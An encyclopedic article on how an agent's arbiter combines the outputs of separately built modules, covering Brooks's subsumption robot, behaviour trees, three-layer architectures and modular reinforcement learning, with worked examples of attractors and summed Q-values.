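# Arbitration between separately optimized modules inside one AI agent

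## What it means to arbitrate between modules in one agent

In robotics and artificial intelligence, arbitration is the step that turns the competing outputs of an agent's modules into the agent's next action. Suppose a robot that carries parcels along pavements has three main modules. *Deliver* plans the route to the customer, *recharge* tracks the battery and heads for the charging dock when the charge runs low, and *safety* keeps the robot clear of people. Their outputs are compatible for most of a trip. Then the battery drops to 15 percent while a pedestrian stands close to the shortest route. *Deliver* now outputs a command to drive on, *recharge* a command to turn back, and *safety* a command to leave the pedestrian more room. The robot has only one set of wheels, so it needs arbitration to turn these commands into a single movement.

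A module is a part of an agent that someone designed or trained for its own objective and that can propose or veto actions. The arbiter is whatever turns the modules' outputs into the one action the agent takes. In the robot that Rodney Brooks described in 1986, the arbiter is a set of wires through which some modules suppress others. It can also be a formula, a trained network, or a switch that hands an aircraft over to a simpler backup controller. *Tool Macgyvering* (2020), a paper on robots that improvise tools, describes two common strategies. In action selection, the arbiter picks one module's behaviour and drops the rest. In behavioural fusion, it blends the behaviours into a weighted sum. Blending suits quantities such as speed and steering angle, but it doesn't work for discrete choices such as whether to dock or drive on.

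An agent can have parts and an arbiter without the parts being modules in this sense. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers, called stabilize, avoid, approach and explore, and an arbiter that weights their proposals. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce one total loss, or measure of error, so a disagreement between "avoid" and "approach" is a division of labour under a single objective. The delivery robot differs because nobody trained its parts against a common measure.

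### Why engineers build the parts separately

One reason to optimize modules separately is that they can be reused. *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2010) simulates a walker on a littered sidewalk, with one learned module for staying on the path, one for avoiding obstacles and one for picking up litter. An obstacle module like this can be used again for someone running to catch a bus, without being trained from scratch. Separate modules also have fewer situations to learn, because the number of situations a learner has to tell apart grows exponentially with the number of variables it tracks. If a delivery module distinguishes 1,000 situations, a recharging module 100 and a safety module 1,000, the three have 2,100 situations to learn in total, while a single learner that must handle every combination has 100 million.

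There is some experimental support for the saving. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on a simulated task that required keeping several internal quantities in balance, as an animal must stay both fed and watered. The agent with a separate learner for each quantity needed less data than a single network and coped better with disturbances outside its training. This is only one kind of task, but it resembles the delivery robot's problem fairly closely.

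Building modules separately also suits the way people divide work. Bryson, in *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, argues that a module can reasonably detect when it *can* act, but that judging when it *should* act takes more information than a self-contained module ought to have. Her example is a patrol robot at a corridor junction. The junction looks the same on every visit, but the correct turn depends on where the robot has just been and where it has to go next. If a separate arbiter holds that knowledge, the people who write the task modules need not know which other modules exist or how they rank. However, Bryson says that writing the arbiter became exponentially more complex as modules multiplied, and she gives this as one cause of the plateau that behaviour-based robotics reached after its early successes.

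Modules can also differ in the standard of proof they meet. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot navigates using packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a shared body of robot software. These packages locate the robot and plan its path by probabilistic methods, which occasionally produce an unsafe motion. A second, much smaller program stops the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The team verified this program with a model checker, a tool that explores every behaviour a program can produce. Model checking suits a handful of rules far better than a full navigation system. The proof covers the stopping rule but not the low-level sensor processing and message-passing on which the rule depends.

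### How sound parts make a bad whole

Testing each module by its own measure does not test how the modules work together. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents and breakdowns in which no component failed. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas explain that analysing parts one at a time works only if each part behaves in the whole as it does alone and no feedback loops run between the parts.

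A feedback loop ended the run of Alice, a self-driving Ford van that a team from Caltech and its partners entered in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles that the US defence research agency DARPA organised. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) reconstructed what happened. Three pieces of the control system mattered:

- an obstacle-avoidance module, which braked hard when the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its planned path;
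- a path planner, which drew a new path after such a stop;
- a limiter, which restricted how fast the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the steering hardware.

On a sharp left turn into traffic, the planner produced a path too tight for the limiter to allow. Alice deviated from the path, so the avoidance module braked. The planner responded to the lower speed with an even sharper turn. This cycle repeated until Alice was stopping and starting in the middle of a busy intersection, close to a collision, and the organisers disqualified it. The team had tested every component, but against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others. More than 300 miles of autonomous test driving had not exposed the problem.

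Sometimes the only damage is wasted time. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes robots that explored an underground course using an optimistic planner, which proposed where to go, and a cautious planner, which checked whether the robot could get there. When an obstacle blocked a passage, the cautious planner correctly kept the robot out. But the optimistic planner received no feedback about the refusal, so it kept proposing the same passage and slowed the mission.

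All these cases involve a distinction that *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws between the performance objective, which specifies the behaviour people want from the agent, and the learning objective, the feedback that modifies a learner's behaviour. The delivery company wants parcels to arrive, pedestrians to stay unhurt and the robot to come home, but none of the robot's modules is trained on this combined goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates the danger with a house-building agent that creates a sub-agent to work only on stairs. The stairs should matter only as part of a house, but a sub-agent with the full goal of building a house would be a second house-builder, and splitting the task would have gained nothing. Splitting a task therefore creates some mismatch between a sub-agent's goal and the overall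 goal. *Embedded Agency* is fairly optimistic about subsystems that people design explicitly, and raises more concern about those that arise unplanned when a training process searches through many possible solutions.

### One agent or several

If the modules have their own objectives, the robot might be one agent or several. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating architecture for robots, counts a component as an agent if and only if it has a lasting identity, goals of its own and the authority to decide. A model that keeps no state and runs only when the agent invokes it is a tool. In the paper's words, "agents negotiate, tools are called." The recharge module arguably has a goal, which is to keep enough charge in the battery, but it has no identity apart from the robot and no authority to move the wheels. By this criterion, the module is not an agent and the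 robot is a single agent.

The criterion is harder to apply when a module holds a veto. AEROS includes a runtime layer that can block any action the robot's agent requests. This power looks much like decision authority, yet Qin and colleagues assign all such authority to the agent. They also acknowledge that dividing one robot among several agents has advantages, including independent testing and fault containment, and they call a rigorous comparison of the two designs an open question.

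*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests another way to distinguish an entity's subsystems from sub-entities with autonomy of their own. The entity can configure its subsystems as it pleases, including their goals, but it cannot simply change a sub-entity's goals. By this test, the delivery robot's recharge module is again a subsystem, since the company's engineers can rewrite its objective whenever they like. A sealed module from an outside supplier would be harder to classify. Rothkopf and Ballard offer the most practical consideration, which is that modules sharing a body also share its actions, so all the active ones must end up with the same choice. For a similar reason, Bryson suspects that engineers who build "multi-agent" systems on a single machine, with a fairly fixed design, would do better to treat them as one modular agent.

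### One table, three arbiters

Expressing the modules' outputs as numbers makes clear how much depends on the arbiter. The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step and is trained to increase. A completed delivery might bring 10 and a near miss −5. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth about 7.3 now.

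A Q-value puts these together. It is a module's estimate of the total future reward, on its own scale, that follows from taking an action now. If *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the next one, and γ the discount factor, then the Q-value of action *a* in situation *s* is the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

on the assumption that the agent takes *a* and follows some policy from then on. An agent with a single module and accurate Q-values has an easy job, because it can take the action with the highest one. The delivery robot has three columns of them.

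| Action | Deliver | Recharge | Safety | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Detour | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Dock | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A priority scheme ranks the modules, and the highest-ranked active module determines the action. When the battery is low, the recharge module is active, and if the designers ranked it highest, the robot docks. An arbiter that adds the modules' scores sends the robot straight on, past the pedestrian, because driving on totals 8, the detour 7 and the dock 6. The safety module's score for driving on is included in that total, but it would have to fall below −3 for the detour to win. Doubling all the safety scores would also make the detour win. A more cautious arbiter first excludes every action with a safety score below −1, then adds up the scores of the rest. This rules out driving on, so the robot takes the detour.

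The same modules, with the same scores, therefore produce three different behaviours without any retraining. Details inside an arbiter also affect the behaviour. If the designers rank safety first, the detour and the dock tie at 0, and the next module in the ranking decides. The deliver module would pick the detour, while the recharge module would pick the dock. If the designers relax the exclusion threshold from −1 to −3, driving on becomes admissible again and wins.

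An operator in the company's control room would see the robot dock, carry on or turn aside, all of which look like ordinary operation. When the summing arbiter sends the robot past the pedestrian, the safety module's score of −2 for that action stays in memory only until the next set of scores overwrites it. No component has malfunctioned, so an alarm that responds to malfunctions does not go off. This is a hidden conflict, meaning a clash between modules that the agent resolves internally without recording it or showing it to its overseers.

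### Four questions to ask of an arbiter

Four questions make it possible to compare designs as far apart as a wired laboratory robot and a car with two driving systems.

1. What do the modules send? It may be a single command, a score for every action, or only a veto. In the table the detour is no module's sole favourite, so an arbiter that received one favourite from each module could easily miss it.
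2. Who or what chooses? A designer may have fixed a ranking years earlier, or training may have shaped the arbiter, in which case no one ever wrote the rule down.
3. What information does the choice rely on? Alice's planner kept drawing turns that the steering limiter would not permit at that speed. The patrol robot at its junction cannot pick a corridor from its current surroundings alone.
4. What record does a conflict leave? The AEROS runtime logs every blocked action, together with the module it came from and the circumstances. A log of that kind suits an arbiter that blocks things. The summing arbiter blocks nothing, so its engineers would have to store the losing scores along with the winning action to find out afterwards that the safety module had objected.

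## Brooks's layered robot: fixed priorities

In the mid-1980s, most researchers controlled mobile robots with a series of programs. The first built a model of the surroundings from sensor readings, the next planned a route through the model, and the last carried out the plan. The robot could not move until every program worked. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by task instead. His robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had one layer of control for avoiding contact with objects, a second for wandering and a third for heading towards distant places. He built and debugged the lowest layer as a complete control system, then added the others on top without altering it. He called the design a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

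The robot was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall. It had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. A separate computer did most of the processing and exchanged data with the robot by radio.

### The three layers

Each layer consists of small processors. Brooks calls all of them modules, though some only filter sensor data and propose no action.

Level 0 keeps the robot from touching obstacles. Its Sonar module turns sonar echoes into a map of nearby obstacles, and two paths lead from the map to the wheels. On one, Collide checks for anything directly ahead and sends a halt signal to Forward, the module that drives the robot forward. On the other, Feelforce treats every detected object as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the repulsions into a single force. If the force is strong enough, Runaway sends a command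 to Turn, which rotates the robot on the spot and then passes the forward part of the movement to Forward.

Level 1 makes the robot wander. Its Wander module generates a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines this heading with the force from Feelforce and sends the resulting command to Turn.

Level 2 steers the robot toward distant places. Brooks planned to find open corridors with a pair of cameras, but that part was unfinished, so he used a sonar-based corridor finder. The Whenlook module starts looking for a corridor when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid until the robot has covered the distance to the goal. Integrate tracks the distance covered by adding up the wheels' movements.

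### Suppression and inhibition

The modules send messages along wires, with no acknowledgement of receipt. A higher layer interferes with a lower one through an extra wire, in one of two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on a module's input. A message on the extra wire enters the module in place of the usual input, and for a set time the module receives nothing from its usual source.
- **Inhibition** acts on a module's output. After a message arrives on the extra wire, anything the module sends along that output for a set time is lost, and nothing replaces it.

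Brooks wrote the link between Avoid and Turn as a single line of code:

`(defwire 1 (avoid command) ((suppress (turn command) 20.0)))`

The 1 marks the wire as part of level 1. It runs from Avoid's command output to Turn's command input, which otherwise receives commands from Runaway. When Avoid sends a command, the wire delivers it to Turn and blocks any command from Runaway for the next 20 seconds. Level 2 has two similar links.

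| Sender | What it overrides | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Runaway's commands to Turn | Suppression | The robot follows an adjusted heading instead of simply fleeing |
| Pathplan | Wander's headings to Avoid | Suppression | The robot heads for its goal instead of wandering |
| Whenlook | Wander's headings | Inhibition | The robot doesn't wander off while it looks for a corridor |

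These wires determine which command takes effect, using priorities Brooks fixed when he attached them. They don't compare how urgent two commands are. Any message from Avoid replaces Runaway's command, whether the force behind that command is slight or overwhelming.

If a higher layer crashes and stops sending messages, the time limits return control to the lower layer. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes a stricter rule, under which a higher module has to keep sending messages to stay in control. Each message gives it control of the wire for only two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. This protects against a module that stops sending messages, but not against one that keeps sending bad commands.

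### Why the robot still avoids obstacles

A wandering robot still avoids obstacles, even though level 1 outranks level 0. Avoid replaces Runaway's command, but both modules receive the same force from Feelforce. Avoid adds that force to the desired heading, so an obstacle on the left bends the robot's path to the right. Collide can also still halt the robot, because no level-1 wire touches its halt signal.

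This depends on how Brooks wrote Avoid, not on the ranking alone. A level-1 module that ignored Feelforce could still have displaced Runaway, and then only the halt signal would have kept the robot from hitting a chair.

In an earlier version of the design, a higher layer could switch avoidance off. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) describes a level-2 module called Grabber, which blocked Runaway so that the robot would stay still while its sensors took stable readings. Brooks noted that this left the robot unable to avoid oncoming objects for about two seconds. Another module, Straighten, blocked the halt signal for 2.5 seconds while the robot turned on the spot, on the grounds that a turning robot cannot drive into anything. Brooks tested this version only in simulation. In the 1986 version, Whenlook blocks wandering but not Runaway.

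Some later designs borrow the name "subsumption" but reverse Brooks's order, in which avoidance sits at the bottom and the higher layers build on it. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a tutoring system of several language-model agents and bases their priority scheme on subsumption. Safety ranks first, followed by assessment, feedback, scaffolding and motivation. If a student has not yet attempted a problem, the safety agent's refusal suppresses another agent's proposal to give a full hint.

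### What the robot did

The robot spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a computer machine room. With level 0 alone, it found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people working together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room. It detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal, even if it had to squeeze through narrow gaps.

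The robot hit nothing in these hours, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He doesn't report the number of runs or compare the controller with another one. The trials therefore show that the layers could work together on a real robot, but not how often they would fail.

### The standstill

The robot could get stuck when faulty sonar readings led the corridor finder to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. It drove towards the wall and usually stopped where the goal's pull and the wall's repulsion nearly cancelled. There, Avoid sent no command because it ignored any movement that would take less than a second.

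Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let the goal pull the robot towards the wall with a constant strength of 1, and let the wall push back with a strength of 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance in metres. The net pull is then

1 − 1/*d*²

At 2 metres the net pull is 0.75, so the robot advances. At 1 metre it is zero. If Avoid ignores any net force weaker than 0.2, the robot stops at about 1.12 metres.

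Every module was working as designed. Pathplan still had its goal, but in the 1985 code it sends a heading and then waits for a report of movement before sending another, so it sent nothing more while the robot stood still. Feelforce was reporting a strong push from the wall. Avoid had only the small sum of the heading and the push. No module represented that the goal was out of reach or that the two inputs were cancelling each other. This is a very pure case of hidden conflict, because the conflict existed only in the arithmetic, and the resulting force, close to zero, was the same as if there had been neither a goal nor a wall.

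Whenlook ended the standstill by detecting that the robot was idle and starting a search for another corridor. It responds to idleness whatever the cause, so it would have done the same after a successful trip. It also resets Pathplan, abandoning the unreached goal. The design does not record the failure, so if the sonars repeated their error, the corridor finder could choose the same goal again.

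Brooks did not regard debugging as a serious difficulty, because anyone can watch how such a robot interacts with the world. Watching works well when a robot bumps into chairs, but less well when it stands still, because a robot that has settled in an open space looks the same as one whose goal lies behind a wall.

### Are the layers really separate?

In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat credits subsumption with dramatic early success at moving robots quickly without collisions, but doubts that its layers are independent. He quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with the architecture in 1991. They found that higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour can force a redesign of the whole controller. They also argued that a low layer should sometimes override a high one.

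In the 1985 version of Brooks's robot, repulsion weakens with the fifth power of distance instead of the square. With the numbers used above, this would stop the robot at about 1.05 metres instead of 1.12. Changing a level-0 formula therefore changes where a level-2 trip breaks down. Brooks also admitted he was not completely happy that level 0 had an output only level 2 used, which meant that whoever designed level 0 had to know something about level 2.

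Brooks answers, in effect, that nobody needs to change the lower layers. He points to Genghis, a six-legged robot whose builders added each new ability, such as walking over rough ground or following people, without altering the network they had already debugged. This is good evidence that new layers can be added to old ones, but it does not answer Hartley and Pipitone's complaint about what happens when a low-level behaviour or the hardware does have to change.

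Brooks also tried to reduce the direct links between behaviours by letting them communicate through the world. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from desks, began to search for a can with its arm when its wheels stopped turning, without any message from another module that a can was near. Hartley and Pipitone found this approach useful in only a few cases, because very similar situations can mean different things in different contexts. Gat adds that there is no record of Herbert completing a whole retrieval flawlessly, though he grants that its task was ambitious.

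Arbitration becomes harder as behaviours are added, and Bryson claims that the difficulty grows exponentially. Counting the possible combinations helps to explain this claim. If each module can be active or inactive, four modules have 16 combinations and twelve have 4,096. A single ranking covers all of them only if the same order suits every situation. Brooks conceded part of the point in 1990, when he listed combining more than a dozen behaviours among the problems his approach still had to solve. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he also treats the extent to which behaviours must rely on and interfere with each other as a central research question.

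Bryson's remedy is the separate arbiter, which in her design holds a context-dependent hierarchy of priorities. On a robot she programmed this way, one component determined whether the robot was travelling normally or backing away after a collision. Other modules handled the sensors and worked out the speed and direction.

### A central selector, as in the vertebrate brain

Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, reach a similar recommendation from neuroscience. They find much in the brain that resembles subsumption. In one experiment, animals that had learned to fear a tone gradually stopped reacting to it when it no longer came with a shock. After researchers damaged the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength. The lower structure had apparently kept the response while the higher one suppressed it.

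However, Prescott and colleagues argue that fixed links cannot easily resolve conflicts between systems scattered across the brain. They propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a central selector. By default, these structures keep a brake on the systems that produce movement. Competing systems send them signals whose strength depends on what the animal senses and needs. The strongest signal releases the brake on its own system's movement, while the brakes on its rivals stay on or tighten. Unlike a suppression wire, the selector compares the signals, so a hungry animal can keep eating through a faint noise but still flee from a loud one.

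A central selector can also save wiring. If each of *n* modules can inhibit every other, the design needs *n*(*n* − 1) links. A selector needs only 2*n*, one in and one out for each module. For ten modules, that is 90 links against 20, and an eleventh module would add 20 links to the first design and two to the second. The saving is smaller compared with a strict ranking, where modules can inhibit only those ranked below them and ten modules need at most 45 links.

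Some evidence comes from rats with brain lesions that leave the inhibition of movement in place. These rats make no spontaneous movements for about a day. They later recover the ability to walk and eat, but often walk into a corner and stay there for a long time, repeating the same stepping and head movements. Prescott and colleagues compare this with a behaviour-based robot stuck in a corner, turning left and right over and over. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't test a robot with a central selector.

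With such a selector, Brooks's robot would probably still have got stuck, but in a different way. The selector would have picked either the goal or the wall, so the two could not have cancelled out. But the robot might then have rocked back and forth, advancing until avoiding the wall took priority and retreating until reaching the goal did. Prescott and colleagues recommend some persistence, a bias towards the currently selected behaviour, to prevent needless switching. This would slow the rocking, but the robot would still need a way to detect that it could not reach the goal. Centralising the choice also carries a risk. *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture* warns that a controller that focuses attention centrally may fail to notice dangers.

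### Where later designs put the priorities

Around 1990, at least three groups developed, more or less independently, what Gat calls the three-layer architecture. A *controller* runs fast feedback loops from sensors to motors, with little or no memory. A *sequencer* selects which loops run and sets their parameters, using a memory of what has happened. A *deliberator* does the slow work, such as planning. The sequencer gives the controller instructions, so it doesn't need to overwrite signals inside the controller.

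Fixed priorities can be written in ordinary program code, where anyone can read the ranking. Gat's robot Alfred constantly ran a safety routine that was a list of conditions in order of priority. If the robot had collided with something while moving forward, it backed up. Otherwise, it stopped if an obstacle was very close, slowed down if one was a little further off, and sped up if there was none.

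Gat also asks that the controller's algorithms detect their own failures so that other layers can respond. When an obstacle was directly ahead, Alfred's basic avoidance code did not favor left or right, so the robot did not turn. A separate routine then turned it left and right through widening angles until it could move on. When Alfred had to find its way out of a room, a time limit made it give up on one possible door and try the next. Brooks's robot had no equivalent, because no part of it treated a goal as failed. The three-layer pattern is still in use. *TypeGo* (2026), a robot runtime built around language models, adds a reflex layer for quick reactions and a scheduler that arbitrates between tasks.

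Behaviour trees, which came from the computer games industry, express priority through the order of their branches. The root of the tree regularly sends out a signal called a tick, which visits the highest-priority branch first, by convention the leftmost (*Flexible Behavior Trees*, 2022). A Fallback node runs its second branch only if the first fails (*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, 2022). A delivery robot's Fallback node might have branches for keeping clear of people, recharging and delivering, in that order. An engineer would change the priorities by moving a branch.

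*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) shows how to turn any subsumption architecture into an equivalent Fallback node, assuming the highest-ranked active controller takes over the whole robot. But Brooks's wiring allowed partial overrides, since Avoid replaced one input and left the halt signal alone. Behaviour trees can also contain learned components. In *SharedKV-BT* (2026), a learned model inside a node selects a skill and an object, but a separate check of the result determines whether the robot proceeds to the next stage.

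An explicit order makes the ranking easier to inspect, but it can make conflicts harder to reconstruct afterwards. In Brooks's robot, Runaway kept computing commands while Avoid suppressed them, so an engineer could have logged the discarded messages. A Fallback node doesn't run its later branches while an earlier one is active. While the delivery robot is recharging, its delivery branch computes no command, so there is no rejected command to log.

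## Modular reinforcement learning: adding up what each module wants

The wires in Brooks's robot carried commands but no measure of their importance. In modular reinforcement learning, by contrast, each module learns Q-values for its own reward and sends the arbiter a score for every available action. The arbiter adds the scores and chooses the action with the highest total.

The best-known form of this design comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method the same year called GM-Sarsa, where GM stands for "greatest mass", or largest summed score. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) report in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have since used GM-Sarsa to schedule eye movements, plan maintenance in the petroleum industry and steer interactive stories.

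If modules send their scores for every action, the agent can choose a compromise, such as the delivery robot's detour. If the deliver module's score for the detour rose from 6 to 8, the detour would total 9 and beat driving on, which totals 8, even though the deliver and recharge modules would each still rank another action first.

Russell and Zimdars illustrated the method in two domains that require coordinated behaviour, which *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) lists as racing and scheduling. Russell and Zimdars's main finding was that the sum can give the best possible policy for the whole agent or a clearly worse one, depending on how the modules learn.

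### The illusion of control

A module learns by correcting its Q-values after every step. It moves its old score towards a target, which consists of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the new situation, *s*′. Two common learning methods differ only in how they calculate that second part. For module *j*, the targets are:

- **Q-learning:** *r*ⱼ + γ max *Q*ⱼ(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is the module's own highest score in the new situation
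- **Sarsa:** *r*ⱼ + γ *Q*ⱼ(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning, which is off-policy, instead estimates the value of always taking the module's own best action, even when the agent takes a different one.

Q-learning computes each module's scores as if that module will control the whole agent from the next step on. This assumption usually holds in an agent with a single module, because the agent normally takes the action that module scores highest. In a modular agent, however, the arbiter picks the next action and may choose one that suits another module. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) calls this assumption the "illusion of control".

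A short derivation shows why Sarsa avoids the problem. Once the modules' scores have settled, each one equals its own target on average. Adding up the targets of all the modules gives

Σ *Q*ⱼ(*s*, *a*) = average of [ Σ *r*ⱼ + γ Σ *Q*ⱼ(*s*′, *a*′) ]

The arbiter chooses *a*′ to make the last sum as large as possible. If *Q* stands for the summed score and *r* for the total reward, the equation becomes

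*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation, and its only solution is the Q-values of a perfect single learner trained on the total reward. The modules together have learned the best policy, although none of them was trained on the total.

With Q-learning, the last term is a sum of maxima instead of the maximum of a sum. If one module scores two actions 10 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 10, the sum of the maxima is 20, but no single action is worth more than 10, so the summed scores make the situation look better than it is. Laroche and colleagues point out that this overestimate appears exactly where the modules disagree about the best action.

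### A trap with three items

A small example shows how much damage this can do. An agent on a grid can move one square at a time or stay put. Three items, each worth 1, lie two steps away, one each to the north, east and west. Each item has its own module, trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Action | North item | East item | West item | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Move north | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.358 |
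| Stay put | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

After a move north, the agent is one step from the northern item, so that reward is discounted once. The other two items are three steps away, so their rewards are discounted three times. If the agent stays put, all three items are two steps away and each reward is discounted twice. Moving north, east or west all give the same total, which is lower than the total for staying put, so the agent stays put. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never collects anything.

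The agent cannot achieve either total. The best possible route collects one item on the second step, another on the sixth and the last on the tenth, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹, or about 1.88. To earn 2.43, the agent would have to head north, east and west at once.

A random push does not free the agent. If the push moves the agent one square north, next to an item, the agent goes back to the middle, because that would total 2.43, while collecting the item would total 1 + 0.656 + 0.656, or about 2.31.

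The trap exists whenever staying put has the larger sum:

3γ² > γ + 2γ³

Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (2γ − 1)(1 − γ) > 0, which holds for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1. Designers often choose values in this range, near 1, so that an agent gives distant rewards substantial weight. Two such items would not trap the agent, because γ + γ³ is larger than 2γ² when γ is below 1.

Sarsa gets the agent out of this trap. While the agent stays put, each module's target for staying is 0.9 times its current score for staying, because staying earns no reward. If each score is set to its target, it drops from 0.81 to 0.729 after one step. The total for staying then falls to 2.187, below the 2.358 for moving north. If the agent kept staying put anyway, the scores would shrink towards zero, because staying forever earns nothing. Once the scores have settled on the best route, setting off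 immediately is worth 1.88 and waiting one step first is worth 1.69.

### Attractors in general

The example comes from Laroche and colleagues, though their agent has no option to stay put and instead pushes against a wall to the south forever. They call such a situation an attractor and define it by an inequality. With equal weights for all modules, situation *s* is an attractor if

max Σ *Q*ⱼ(*s*, *a*) < γ Σ max *Q*ⱼ(*s*, *a*)

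The left side is the total for the best available action. The right side is the value of wasting one step and then letting every module follow its own preferred policy at the same time.

Two modules are enough to create an attractor if reaching one goal rules out the other. Suppose the delivery robot can either complete a delivery worth 10 or recharge for a reward of 6, and either one ends its shift. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modules' values for waiting add up to 0.9 × (10 + 6) = 14.4, which is more than the 10 for delivering, so the robot waits. The same happens with any discount factor above 10/16, or 0.625. Laroche and colleagues compare the problem to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between food and water. The donkey's options are equally good, so a coin toss would save it, whereas the robot waits because waiting has a higher total than either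 goal.

An attractor can also cover a group of situations, in which case the agent keeps moving among them without ever reaching a goal. To an observer, this would look more like work than standing still does.

Laroche and colleagues prove that either of two conditions rules out attractors. The first is that no action leaves any module worse off than losing a turn would. This can hold in scheduling, where time spent on one job doesn't set back the others, but not in navigation, where a step towards one place is often a step away from another. The second applies to predictable tasks in which the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. It is that the discount factor is at most 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3, so a reward four steps away would count for at most 1/27 of its value.

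They also tested attractors in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player collects fruit in a maze with 76 positions while avoiding two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit earns a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives a reward of -10. Every possible fruit location had its own module. With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost perfectly but had almost stopped collecting fruit.

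Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the same agent nearly optimal, but also short-sighted. It did poorly once the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because the noise hid the small value of distant fruit. On-policy modules with a discount factor of 0.9 were also nearly optimal without noise, and they beat the short-sighted agent even when the noise in their own rewards had 100 times the variance. This is the best evidence that the learning method, and not just a badly chosen discount factor, caused the poor performance.

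A third option is to calculate each module's scores as if all future actions will be random. This removes attractors but makes an agent too cautious, because a random walker might fall off any bridge it tries to cross. In Pac-Boy, such an agent rarely finished the fruit. The method doesn't guarantee a good policy, but *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, by van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, used this kind of valuation, with the task split into many small rewards, to reach above-human scores on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

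### What the guarantee requires

The proof that Sarsa finds the best policy assumes that every module has information about the full situation. A module needs this because it has to learn the value of the arbiter's next choice, which depends on things outside the module's own job. The recharge module may receive the battery level and the distance to the dock, but it can't predict whether the robot will turn towards the dock without information about parcels or pedestrians.

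This removes much of the reason for having modules, because if each one has to track everything, it has as many situations to learn as a single learner would. Russell and Zimdars note that modules can work with much less information in some cases, but the general proof does not cover those cases. Laroche and colleagues say that convergence is no longer guaranteed when modules see only part of the situation, although their on-policy modules converged in every experiment.

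Q-learning has the opposite strengths. With any fixed arbiter, its scores settle as long as each module's own information is enough to predict what happens next in its part of the task, but they may settle on the wrong values, as in the trap. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accepts this trade-off and treats the combination of separately solved problems as a rough approximation that takes little compute.

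On-policy learning also makes modules harder to reuse. A recharge module trained with Sarsa learns scores that reflect how one particular robot behaves, including how often the other modules override it. If a company moves the module to a robot with different modules, its scores reflect the old robot's behaviour until it relearns them. A Q-learning module avoids this problem, but only because its scores never reflected any real robot's behaviour.

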